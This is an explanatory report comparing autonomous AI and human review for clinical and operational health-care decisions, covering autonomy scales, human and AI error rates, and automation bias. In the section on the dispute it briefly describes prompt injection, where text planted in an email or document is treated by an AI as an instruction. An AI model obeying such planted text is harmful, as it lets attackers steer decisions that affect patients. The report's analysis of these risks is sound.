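# Autonomous AI or a Human in the Loop: Which Is Safer for Clinical and Operational Decisions in Health Care

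## What delegating a decision to AI means, and why people disagree about it

Delegating a decision to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting a computer system's output take effect without a person approving that particular case. Hospitals, clinics and insurers now do this with some decisions and are considering it for others. Doctors, regulators and investors disagree about whether delegation makes care safer, partly because people are vague about what they have handed over.

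### One prescription, four arrangements

When a patient with an underactive thyroid asks for another three months of levothyroxine, a replacement hormone, a physician ordinarily handles the request alone. The physician opens the record, checks that the dose still suits the patient, looks for new diagnoses and medicines, and either signs the renewal or asks the patient to come in. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article in a publication run by Azra Bihorac, gives reasons to think this is more than clerical work. Patients can take levothyroxine safely only with blood tests, and Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, often finds after six months that a patient's history or situation has changed.

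An AI system could read the request and prepare the renewal. If a physician must approve, change or reject each renewal before the pharmacy receives it, there is a human in the loop. If the system sends renewals to the pharmacy itself while a physician reads a weekly sample and can step in, there is a human on the loop. If the system sends renewals and nobody looks at them unless a patient complains, the person is out of the loop, in the terms of the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA). Utah has authorised pilots in which a physician first approves every refill and the tool later sends refills straight to the pharmacist, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An AI tool is autonomous whenever its decision takes effect without a person approving the case, even if someone monitors the results afterwards.

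AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* describe "human-in-the-loop" as "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and distinguish four places where people can exercise control: the design of a tool, its use with a patient, the decision to deploy it, and the monitoring that follows. A hospital could have excellent staff to choose and audit its refill tool but nobody approving individual refills. In this report, "human in the loop" always means that a person approves each individual case.

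A clinician can approve each case individually without meaningfully reviewing it, as when a physician clears 200 renewals in ten minutes. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that Utah's AI office and a state legislator published in November 2026 to define meaningful review. A licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific individual before it reaches the patient, and must have authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes spot checks on a sample, checks made after the patient has the output, and checks that only confirm that the software ran or that a form is complete. It also excludes arrangements in which outputs go through by default unless the clinician blocks them, and reviews by a clinician whose workload, time or information does not allow a real judgement of the case. Many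 arrangements that hospitals would describe as human in the loop do not meet this standard.

A decision can also pass to an AI without anyone choosing to delegate it. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, lists as one condition for calling a system autonomous that no human review is required between its output and clinical action. The definition deliberately includes semi-autonomous systems, whose outputs staff may act on without review because of workflow or infrastructure pressures. An evaluator therefore has to look at what staff do when they are busy as well as at the written procedure.

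### A five-level scale

Terms like "human in the loop" are too coarse for decisions more complicated than a refill. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes a scale of clinical autonomy from A0 to A4. The level names below come from the article, but the thyroid examples are illustrations added here.

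| Level | Name | The thyroid prescription at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system displays the last blood test and the date of the last renewal. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The system recommends renewing at the same dose. The physician writes the order. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The system prepares the complete order, which goes nowhere until the physician releases it. |
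| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The system sends the renewal itself, within fixed limits such as an unchanged dose and a recent normal test. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The system runs the treatment over months, ordering tests and adjusting the dose as results arrive. |

Two of the steps between levels matter more than the others. The first, from A1 to A2, crosses what Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary. At A2 the system prepares an action that is ready to run, and a person must release it. The physician still decides, but agreeing with the system now takes one click, and disagreeing takes more work. At A1 a physician who does nothing produces no order, and agreeing takes some work. This difference is presumably why Liu and Liu require authorisation at this boundary to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

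The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the system acts without anyone authorising the individual case at the time. A physician may well have signed a protocol months earlier that covers every patient on levothyroxine with a normal test, but a tool that relies on that signature still belongs at A3, because the physician authorised a general rule and not this patient's renewal. Utah's draft law has a separate class, called "directive", for systems that carry out a clinical action under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the action.

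Liu and Liu apply the scale to a pairing of task and action within a particular workflow, not to a whole product. One piece of software might sit at A3 for unchanged renewals and at A1 for dose changes, so there is often no single answer to whether a tool is autonomous. They also treat greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital can leave a task at A1 or A2 indefinitely. A level describes who holds authority, not how safe the arrangement is. The article is a conceptual proposal, and Liu and Liu state that their worked examples do not establish that delegated action is reliable or safe.

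### Clinical and operational decisions

Clinical decisions concern treatment, such as renewing the levothyroxine or giving intravenous fluids to a patient with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Operational decisions concern the running of the organisation, such as when an insurer decides whether to pay for a procedure, or a hospital security team decides whether a login from an unfamiliar address may open patient records.

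Operational decisions are not always low-stakes, which complicates the case for automating them first. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a roadmap for AI in kidney care, would let systems carry out "low-risk operational tasks" automatically within limits set by the institution. Its examples include monitoring laboratory values and identifying missing tests, which may well be low-risk but are rather close to treatment. Other operational decisions can affect patients quickly. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful narrowing of the lower spine. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, refused three times to cover a steroid injection that was part of the procedure Magnuson's doctors had planned. At the third refusal, Magnuson learned that AI had made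 the decision. Medicare was deciding on coverage, not providing care, but its refusals obstructed the planned treatment.

So the label is a poor guide to risk, but an evaluator can use it to decide whom to compare the AI with. The comparison is with a physician for a refill, a claims reviewer for a coverage request, and a security analyst for a suspicious login. There is no reason to expect the three to be equally good at their jobs.

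### Ways a decision goes wrong

An error of commission is doing something one should not have done. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) relays a scenario in which a sepsis algorithm advises fluids and an antibiotic for a patient whose kidneys have failed. The algorithm has no information about the kidneys, and its advice, which suits many patients with sepsis, could kill this one.

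An error of omission is a failure to do something necessary, such as not noticing, when renewing levothyroxine for a third time, that the patient's blood test is a year overdue. Omissions are harder to count than mistaken actions because they leave no order or prescription to examine. A tool with no access to laboratory results will repeatedly miss overdue tests, and its logs will show no error.

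Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised study from *npj Digital Medicine* in which researchers gave 48 physicians an AI to help classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%, and only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had got worse. In the last block the AI was wrong every time, so the physicians must have rejected its answer in more than half the cases. They still got about four cases in ten wrong, although the researchers had also mismatched the sounds and images in that block, which would have made it harder for anybody. It was a laboratory task, and 38% of the participants were still in training.

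Correlated failure occurs when many decisions go wrong together because they share a cause, such as the same model or update. Suppose an update makes a refill tool misread the units one laboratory uses to report results. Every patient who uses that laboratory is at risk the same day, whereas a physician who misreads the units endangers only their own patients.

An average error rate doesn't show how much the number of errors varies from year to year. Suppose a health system processes *n* = 10,000 renewals a year with an error rate of *p* = 1%, so that it expects 100 errors. If the errors are independent, the yearly count has a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)), or about 10, and nearly every year brings between 70 and 130 errors. If the errors on any two decisions instead have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. With *ρ* at only 0.05, the standard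 deviation rises to about 223. The average is still 100 errors a year, but most years have fewer and an occasional year has far more. A trial in a year with few errors would make the tool look better than it is. People's errors are not fully independent either, since a whole department can learn the same outdated rule, but few departments share a single point of failure as completely as the users of one model do.

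### The dispute

Supporters of autonomous AI argue that people tire, vary from one another and fall for tricks, so taking them out of a decision removes their errors too. *News and views*, a column on dentistry, lists cognitive bias, stress, fatigue, workload and commercial pressure, and warns that treating the human as the ultimate safeguard overestimates human reliability. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* contrasts an August 2026 essay in the journal JAMA, which favours autonomous AI, with the position of the American Medical Association, which insists that physicians stay in the loop. Opponents of autonomy reply that machines are not necessarily more reliable, because they fail in other ways and at scale. They miss context that a clinician would have. They can also change after approval, so that an agent cleared in January works differently by July, as a lawyer quoted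 by Managed Healthcare Executive points out. And they are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in an email or document so that the AI treats it as an instruction. A third position is that the answer depends on the decision. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) observes that current practice keeps all clinical authority with people and argues for delegating part of it. Letting AI decide some cases alone while sending the rest to a person is usually called selective delegation.

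The first two arguments both need evidence comparing people with AI on the same decision and the same kind of cases, which general facts about either cannot provide. People err often, but a given AI system may not err less, and taking a person out of a decision also removes the chance that they would catch a mistake. Nor does the strangeness of AI failures show that they are more frequent or more harmful than those of a tired physician at the end of a shift. The third position avoids this problem, but it offers no guidance until somebody explains which decisions AI should make alone and which need a person.

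### What an evaluator has to find out

Dividing the dispute into five questions makes it possible to settle with evidence, at least for one decision at a time. The order of the questions matters because the later answers are hard to interpret without the earlier ones.

1. How often do people fail at this decision now? Their error rate on the same kind of cases is the human baseline. Without it, an AI error rate of 2% is neither good nor bad.

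2. How often does the AI fail, and in what ways? The count has to include omissions, and it has to show whether errors gather in one group of patients, one drug or one week.

3. Does human review help? A reviewer catches some of the AI's errors but also makes wrongful overrides, changing correct decisions to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors and spoils a share *w* of the correct decisions, the final error rate is *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w*. Take 10,000 cases with *a* = 2%, *c* = 50% and *w* = 1%. The reviewer fixes 100 errors and creates 98. The more accurate the AI, the fewer errors there are to catch and the more correct decisions there are to spoil. Automation bias makes matters worse by lowering *c*.

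4. How bad are the errors, and how widespread? Ten late refills and one fatal infusion are not comparable as counts. An evaluator also needs to know how many patients a single fault could reach before anyone noticed.

5. Can the decision be taken back? *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the useful point that reversibility belongs to the action and does not depend on who authorised it. A physician's signature does not make a harmful infusion any easier to undo. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, a second viewpoint by the same pair, this time on AI that acts physically on patients, break recoverability into parts that also suit decisions made on a screen: whether someone can detect the failure, whether someone can interrupt it, whether clinicians can reverse it or compensate for it, and whether its consequences stay within bounds. A mistaken levothyroxine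 renewal does fairly well on these, provided that somebody orders the next blood test. Opening patient records to an intruder does badly. The hospital can close the account within minutes of noticing, but it cannot retrieve the records that the intruder has already copied.

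## How often people get these decisions wrong

To learn how often physicians renew levothyroxine when they shouldn't, someone has to review past renewals and decide which ones were wrong, usually without a set of correct answers to check against. Estimates of the human error rate therefore depend on who reviewed the decisions, what information they could see and what they agreed to call an error. Estimates for similar work can differ by a factor of ten or more.

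### Ways to measure the baseline

In a chart review, clinicians read the records of past patients and judge whether a colleague missed something. They can find only what the colleague wrote down, so they tend to undercount errors. *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025) describes a study in which people posing as patients visited general medicine clinics. The charts revealed only 5% of the costs of the inappropriate tests and treatments that followed. At two other hospitals, researchers who followed patients over time and telephoned them found 18 times as many diagnostic adverse events as researchers who reviewed charts. Chart reviewers can also overcount, because a clue looks obvious to someone who knows how the case ended.

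In a blinded second reading, another expert judges the same case without seeing the first expert's answer. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, but nobody knows which, and even when they agree they may share a mistake. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which pairs of general practitioners (GPs) independently reviewed 2,064 consultations in England. At least one reviewer saw a missed diagnostic opportunity in 207 of them, but both saw one in only 35. After discussion, the pairs agreed on 89. Their overall agreement was respectable, with a kappa of 0.63 (0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but mostly because they agreed about consultations in which nothing had gone wrong.

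Seeded test cases avoid the argument over the right answer, because whoever plants the case knows it in advance. Examples include the people posing as patients and the fake phishing emails that security teams send to their own colleagues. But test cases are seldom a fair sample of ordinary work. In *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*, users of the ordinary prescribing system got 34 of 120 test orders (28%) wrong, several times the rates that researchers find in real prescriptions. On the other hand, people who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. Test cases are therefore better for comparing a person with an AI than for estimating how often either is wrong in ordinary work.

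In outcome follow-up, researchers start with patients who turned out to have a disease and look back for a missed chance to diagnose it. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* covers 122,289 hospital admissions for stroke, of which 9.7% followed an earlier emergency visit where doctors might have missed the problem. The researchers subtracted the 4.0% they would have expected by coincidence, leaving 5.7%. Across all the conditions they studied, the adjusted rate rose from 4.0% to 5.3% when they looked back 30 days instead of 14. This method overcounts if the correction for coincidence is too small. It misses patients who died at home or recovered without a diagnosis, as well as those diagnosed with a stroke they never had.

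The choice of denominator can change an error rate as much as the method does. *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors*, the report of the hospital study PROTECT, gives an error rate of 36% per patient chart and 7.5% per item prescribed, based on the same prescriptions. An evaluator comparing a physician with an AI refill tool needs the rate per item, because the tool decides one item at a time.

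### Current estimates

*Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients* (Dalal and colleagues, 2025) reviewed general medicine admissions at one Boston hospital. It oversampled high-risk patients, such as those who died or went to intensive care, then weighted the results to represent all admissions. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) drew its patients at random from five Swiss hospitals. For prescribing, the closest thing to a standard reference is the PRACtICe study (Avery and colleagues), which examined a year of prescriptions for a random 2% of patients at 15 English general practices.

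| Decision | Design | Error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, hospital inpatients, Boston | Two reviewers per chart, 675 cases | 7.2% of admissions had a harmful error, 1.1% a severely harmful one | Dalal and colleagues, in Newman-Toker |
| Diagnosis, hospital inpatients, Switzerland | Two reviewers per chart, 347 patients | 15% of patients had an error, 1.4% one with major harm | Marx and colleagues |
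| Diagnosis, English general practice | Two reviewers per chart, then discussion, 2,057 consultations | 4.3% of consultations | Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues |
| Prescribing and monitoring, English general practice | Chart review, 6,048 items | 4.9% of items, 0.2% severe | Avery |
| Prescribing, hospital | Review of 44,726 items | 7.5% of items | *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* |

The Boston and Swiss figures are closer than they look, because the Boston figure covers only harmful errors. Without the harmless ones, the Swiss rate falls to about 12%. The Swiss reviewers also counted missed opportunities in patients who never received a final diagnosis. It is hard to know how much of the remaining gap is real, because the two Swiss reviewers disagreed about 48 charts and independently saw an error in the same 18.

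The general practice figure is lower partly because roughly half of the consultations involved no new diagnosis. Among the rest, the rate was between 7% and 8%. An AI that only makes diagnoses should be compared with that rate.

Newman-Toker points out that most of this research largely ignores false positives, meaning diagnoses of diseases that patients do not have. A cautious AI that sends every dizzy patient for a brain scan would miss very few strokes and might appear to beat physicians comfortably, because nobody had counted the physicians' unnecessary scans.

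Prescribing error rates vary even more. *Prevalence, contributing factors, and interventions to reduce medication errors*, a systematic review of outpatient care, includes studies with error rates from 0% to 91% of medicines prescribed. *Medication errors in community pharmacies* reports that Danish pharmacists had to correct about 23 in every 10,000 prescriptions, whereas the English rate works out at almost 500 errors per 10,000 items. This gap is probably due at least partly to how errors were detected, since a pharmacist can spot a strength that doesn't exist, but a reviewer with the whole record can also spot an overdue blood test.

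Of these rates, the closest match to the levothyroxine renewal, though not exact, comes from *The frequency and nature of prescribing problems by GPs-in-training (REVISiT)* (Salema, Bell and colleagues, 2022). A pharmacist checked about 100 items from each of ten trainees and found errors in 16 (7.6%) of the 210 repeat prescriptions that the trainees had reissued unchanged. With so few items, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 12%. The trainees had also spoken to all of these patients, which physicians often don't do before a refill.

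*Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care* gives an error rate of 2% to 5% in radiology and pathology, compared with up to 15% in other clinical fields. Those averages include many easy images. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, asked 115 pathologists to read slides that an expert panel had already diagnosed. The pathologists matched the panel 96% of the time on invasive cancer but only 48% of the time on atypia, a growth of abnormal cells that is not cancer. The set contained more difficult slides than pathologists normally see, so the overall agreement of 75% understates everyday agreement. But even the three experts on the panel agreed unanimously on only 75% of the cases before discussing them, so when an AI disagrees with a pathologist about atypia, it is not obvious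 which is wrong.

### Disputed totals of deaths

People who argue for autonomous AI often cite the number of deaths from medical error. *To Err Is Human* (Institute of Medicine, 1999) estimated 44,000 to 98,000 a year in US hospitals. Makary and Daniel (2016), in the *BMJ*, raised the estimate to about 251,000 and called medical error the third leading cause of death in the United States. Later papers repeat that claim, including *Bringing the clinical laboratory into the strategy to advance diagnostic excellence*.

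Critics object that Makary and Daniel extrapolated to the whole country from a few studies containing few deaths. A more basic problem is that a patient can suffer an error but die of something else. For *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, Hayward and Hofer (2001) had physicians review 111 deaths, and the physicians rated about 23% as at least possibly preventable. The estimate fell to 0.5% when Hayward and Hofer adjusted for disagreement between reviewers and counted only patients who would have lived another three months in good cognitive health with the best care.

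Estimates for diagnosis alone are no more certain. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) call the old figure of 40,000 to 80,000 hospital deaths a year a "back-of-the-napkin estimate". *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates 795,000 serious harms, counting both deaths and permanent disabilities. It multiplies the number of people who get each dangerous disease by the share doctors misdiagnose and the share of those who are seriously harmed, then extrapolates to other diseases, so an error in any of these numbers makes the total wrong too. Extrapolating the Boston study to every US admission gives about 376,000 serious harms in hospitals alone, but given that study's statistical uncertainty, the figure could be anywhere from about 190,000 to 570,000.

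England's medication figures have similar problems. In *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden*, Elliott et al. (2020) estimated 237 million medication errors a year. Hospital Pharmacy Europe's *High level of medication errors in UK fortunately not clinically important* reports that 72% of these errors were likely to cause minimal harm and 2% could have caused severe harm. Over half were made in giving the medicine, and only 21% in prescribing it. The estimate of more than 1,700 resulting deaths rests on the assumption that avoidable drug reactions correspond to medication errors, because no one had linked the errors to patient outcomes.

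An evaluator does not need to resolve these disputes, because even an accurate national total would not show how many human decisions produced it, or how many of those decisions resembled the one a hospital wants to delegate.

### Where people fail

Tired doctors make more mistakes, although the evidence is not entirely consistent. In a trial by Landrigan and colleagues (2004), intensive care interns randomly assigned to a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, made 36% more serious errors than those assigned to shorter shifts. But in a larger trial that Landrigan's group published in 2020, doctors in training in children's intensive care units made more serious errors on the schedule without 24-hour shifts. That schedule had left some of them with more patients each, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. Shortening shifts can apparently reduce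 errors from fatigue but add errors from heavier workloads.

Time of day has a smaller effect, or at least one that is harder to detect. Linder, Doctor and colleagues (2014), in *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics*, found that the odds of an antibiotic prescription for a respiratory infection were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first. Marx and colleagues found errors in 17% of patients admitted during the day and 14% of those admitted at night, which was not a significant difference. However, only 52 patients in their study had errors, and the hour of admission is a poor guide to when someone made the mistake.

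Interruptions seem to matter more. Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018) watched emergency physicians write 239 medication orders and found that the error rate nearly tripled when they were interrupted. The study was observational, and physicians may make more errors on a chaotic shift for other reasons.

Doctors are known to miss rare conditions more often. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* cites miss rates of 2.2% for heart attacks and 62.1% for spinal abscesses, which are rare infections around the spinal cord. Rarity is only part of the explanation. According to Newman-Toker, emergency doctors miss a stroke about 14 times as often when the patient arrives with dizziness as with weakness. They also fail to recognise the most common inner-ear cause of vertigo more than 90% of the time. The low miss rate for heart attacks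 followed years of work on new tests, chest pain protocols and financial incentives, so human performance can improve considerably without delegating decisions to AI.

Clinicians often dismiss computer alerts that warn of allergies, interactions or unsuitable doses. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians had overridden 53% of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate, which implies that clinicians wrongly dismissed roughly a quarter of all alerts. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the overrides of warnings about kidney function. Clinicians who were usually right to dismiss allergy alerts presumably got used to dismissing the kidney warnings as well.

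### What people do well

The allergy overrides also show that clinicians can usefully catch cases that a general rule does not fit. An alert fires because a record contains the word "penicillin", but a clinician who knows that the patient has since taken penicillin without trouble can disregard it.

People can also seek information they haven't been given. Marx and colleagues describe a patient with two weeks of worsening confusion, for which an earlier brain scan had suggested possible dementia. During physiotherapy the patient twice froze and twitched. The team repeated the scan and performed a lumbar puncture. When neither explained the decline, they recorded the brain's electrical activity, found signs of epilepsy and started a drug that helped quickly. The reviewers classified the case as a diagnostic error, reasonably, because the team had been slow. Still, the team found the answer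 only because people kept looking once the obvious explanation no longer matched the symptoms.

Physicians do not show this curiosity reliably. In the same study, the most common failings were not considering the correct diagnosis, in 77% of the patients with errors, and not ordering the necessary tests, in 60%. A fair comparison between an AI and physicians would include the physicians who lacked curiosity.

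People also stop to check when they are unsure. A physician can ask a patient to come in before approving a renewal, and a pharmacist who doubts a prescription can phone the prescriber. *Medication errors in community pharmacies* summarises a Korean collection of 8,098 prescribing errors, of which 86% were near misses. Such reports probably overrepresent caught errors, since nobody can report an error that went unnoticed. They still show that errors reach patients at a lower rate than prescribers make them. If a hospital replaces the physician with an AI and keeps the pharmacist, it should include the pharmacist's checks when it compares the AI with the physician.

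### People against formulas

Researchers were comparing human judgement with mechanical rules long before anyone proposed letting a language model renew prescriptions. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* distinguishes clinical from mechanical prediction. In clinical prediction, a person considers the available facts informally and reaches a judgement. Mechanical prediction uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation, that always gives the same answer for the same facts.

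*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies comparing human judgment with mechanical methods, such as formulas, for predicting human health and behaviour. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and people were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. This is strong evidence that experts are not necessarily better than formulas, particularly as many of the formulas were simple. One likely reason is that formulas are consistent, whereas a person weighs the same blood result differently on different days.

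The result does not settle whether an AI should act alone, because the tasks left out much of what clinicians do. Somebody had already chosen and collected the relevant facts, and the comparison tested only how well each side combined them into a prediction. Neither side had to notice that a test was missing, decide whether to order it, or choose a treatment and deal with the consequences. Meehl himself pointed out that a formula may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema tonight, but a person who learns that the moviegoer has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. Such exceptions are too rare for a formula to learn, but people who are free to override it tend to see exceptions too often. The formulas in the comparison were also fixed equations with known inputs, whereas a modern AI system may read free text and fail in ways that no equation could.

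For levothyroxine, the meta-analysis favours a mechanical rule for judging whether a dose suits a given blood result. It gives much less support for letting a machine decide that the record is complete.

### From an error rate to errors per 10,000 decisions

The PRACtICe study by Avery and colleagues found 296 errors in 6,048 items, or about 4.9 per 100 items. Eleven of the errors were severe, about one for every 550 items.

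- All errors: 296 ÷ 6,048 × 10,000 ≈ 489 per 10,000 items.
- Severe errors: 11 ÷ 6,048 × 10,000 ≈ 18 per 10,000 items.

The first figure is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 440 to 550. The second is based on 11 events, and if those were independent, the interval is about 9 to 33. If an AI tool made 300 errors per 10,000 items, 30 of them severe, it would make far fewer errors than the GPs but may well be more dangerous. The GPs' severe error rate is too imprecise to be sure. Comparing severe errors requires a much larger sample than comparing all errors.

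An average also hides differences between clinicians. In the PROTECT study, consultants made errors in 8.4% of items at teaching hospitals and about 5% at district general hospitals. The most junior doctors showed a similar gap, so the type of hospital made more difference than seniority. This may be because teaching hospitals have sicker patients, or reviewers who look harder for errors.

In a hypothetical group of ten physicians, each handles 1,000 renewals a year. Eight make 25 errors each and two make 145 each, for a total of 490 errors in 10,000 renewals, almost exactly the PRACtICe rate. An AI tool that makes 400 errors per 10,000 renewals makes fewer errors than the group's average but more than eight of the ten physicians. If the hospital gives the tool all the renewals, errors fall from 490 to 400. If it gives the tool only the two weaker physicians' renewals, and the tool's error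 rate stays the same, errors fall to 280.

Finding those two physicians takes more data than hospitals usually collect. A physician with a true error rate of 4.9% averages about five errors per 100 items, but the count will usually fall anywhere between one and nine by chance. A review of 100 items per physician, as in the REVISiT study, could therefore make an ordinary prescriber look excellent or alarming. With 1,000 items each, the count for an ordinary prescriber would usually fall between about 35 and 63, and a physician with 145 errors would be easy to identify.

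## How often AI gets clinical decisions wrong, and in what ways

An AI's error rate, like a physician's, depends on who sets the right answers and what they count as an error. AI is easier to test, though, because researchers can give the same case to dozens of systems and reword it as often as they like. Most of the systems in these studies are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language.

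### The NOHARM benchmark

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed count so far of AI's clinical errors. They posted the paper in December 2025 and revised it in 2026 with newer models. They started from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist answers from the record without seeing the patient. From these they built 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, and disguised them by altering details that did not matter. Specialists then chose ten changes to each case, such as an extra item of medical history, that made it look different without changing what a doctor should do. This added 1,000 variants to the 100 original cases.

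To score the answers, Wu and colleagues listed 4,249 things a doctor might plausibly do across the 100 cases. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9, giving 12,747 ratings. Leaving out an action the doctor should take, rated 7 or higher, is an error of omission. Recommending one the doctor should avoid, rated 3 or lower, is an error of commission. For a simple urinary infection, a urine test would be near the top of the scale and an opioid near the bottom. Recommending or omitting an action rated from 4 to 6 is not an error. Errors are mild for actions rated 7 or 3, moderate for 8 or 2, and severe for 9 or 1, but an error counts as severe only if all three raters independently called it severe.

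The main comparison covered 20 general-purpose LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical literature before they answer. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also calculated that a doctor who always did nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

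So even the worst system was better than no advice, but the 37% also makes the other figures less impressive. Someone who does nothing can only make errors of omission, so only about 37 of the 100 cases contained an action that all three raters thought it severely harmful to leave out. The worst system made a severe error in about two-thirds as many cases as a doctor who never answered the letter, and the best in about a thirteenth as many.

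These rates are not comparable with the 1.1% of Boston admissions that involved a severely harmful diagnostic error. The Boston reviewers counted harm to real patients, whereas NOHARM counts harm that could follow if somebody carried out the advice and did nothing else. The NOHARM cases were hard enough that a physician had asked a specialist about them. The scoring was also strict. An automated grader built from LLMs often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. However, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78).

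ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* (2026) still reports figures from the first version: severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, with omissions making up 76.6% of errors.

Some of the errors were avoidable. When Wu and colleagues asked explicitly for a complete answer, the general-purpose models improved but the clinical tools got worse, probably because the tools' makers had already tuned their instructions. Review by a second model often helped too, provided that the final reviewer was a strong model. Results were on average 2.6 percentage points better when models reviewed another model's work than when they reviewed their own. Models from different companies apparently share fewer mistakes, which is relevant to the risk of correlated failure.

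### Physicians on the same cases

Wu and colleagues also recruited 101 physicians, mostly in internal medicine, family medicine and emergency medicine, for a randomised crossover study. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions, so that the researchers could compare each one's work across conditions. In one condition, physicians could use internet search and reference works but no AI. In another, they had a chat window to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. In the last, they could use anything they liked, including AI.

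The plans received the same kind of score as the models' answers, called a severity-weighted F1. It combines precision *P*, the share of recommended actions that the experts approved, with recall *R*, the share of necessary actions that the plan included:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Moderate items count 8 times as much as mild ones, and severe items count 24 times as much. A plan with 90% precision and 50% recall scores only 64%, so a physician cannot score well by listing only a few correct items.

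In both arms with access to AI, physicians scored modestly higher than those without it. The gap was larger between physicians who actually used AI and those who didn't, but that comparison is less reliable because physicians chose whether to use it, and their choice may have depended on their skill or on the case. Even with AI's help, physicians scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

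The chat transcripts help explain this. Physicians who used the assistant averaged 1.8 exchanges with it per case, and they often left its good recommendations out of their plans. They also included good recommendations that the assistant had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added everything the assistant suggested to their own plans, the merged plans would have been better than both the physicians' plans and the assistant's.

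This is encouraging, but nobody wrote the merged plans. A physician who reviews an AI's suggestions will reject some good advice, and adopting every suggestion would mean no longer reviewing them. The scoring also rewards completeness, which is easier for a machine than for a busy doctor, although both sides had nearly the same instructions. The physicians wrote their own plans with an AI to consult (level A1 on the scale from Liu and Liu) rather than approving or rejecting an AI's finished decision, so the study is weak evidence of how well a human in the loop would catch errors.

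### Diagnosis in the emergency department

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians on 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and the physicians received the text of each patient's medical record as it stood at three points in the visit and listed the likely diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows the share of patients whose list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

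| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients and the better of the two physicians for about 42. By admission, the gap had shrunk to two patients, so the AI's advantage was greatest when the least information was available. But two physicians are a very small sample, and their results differed by up to nine percentage points. The physicians who scored the lists agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.51).

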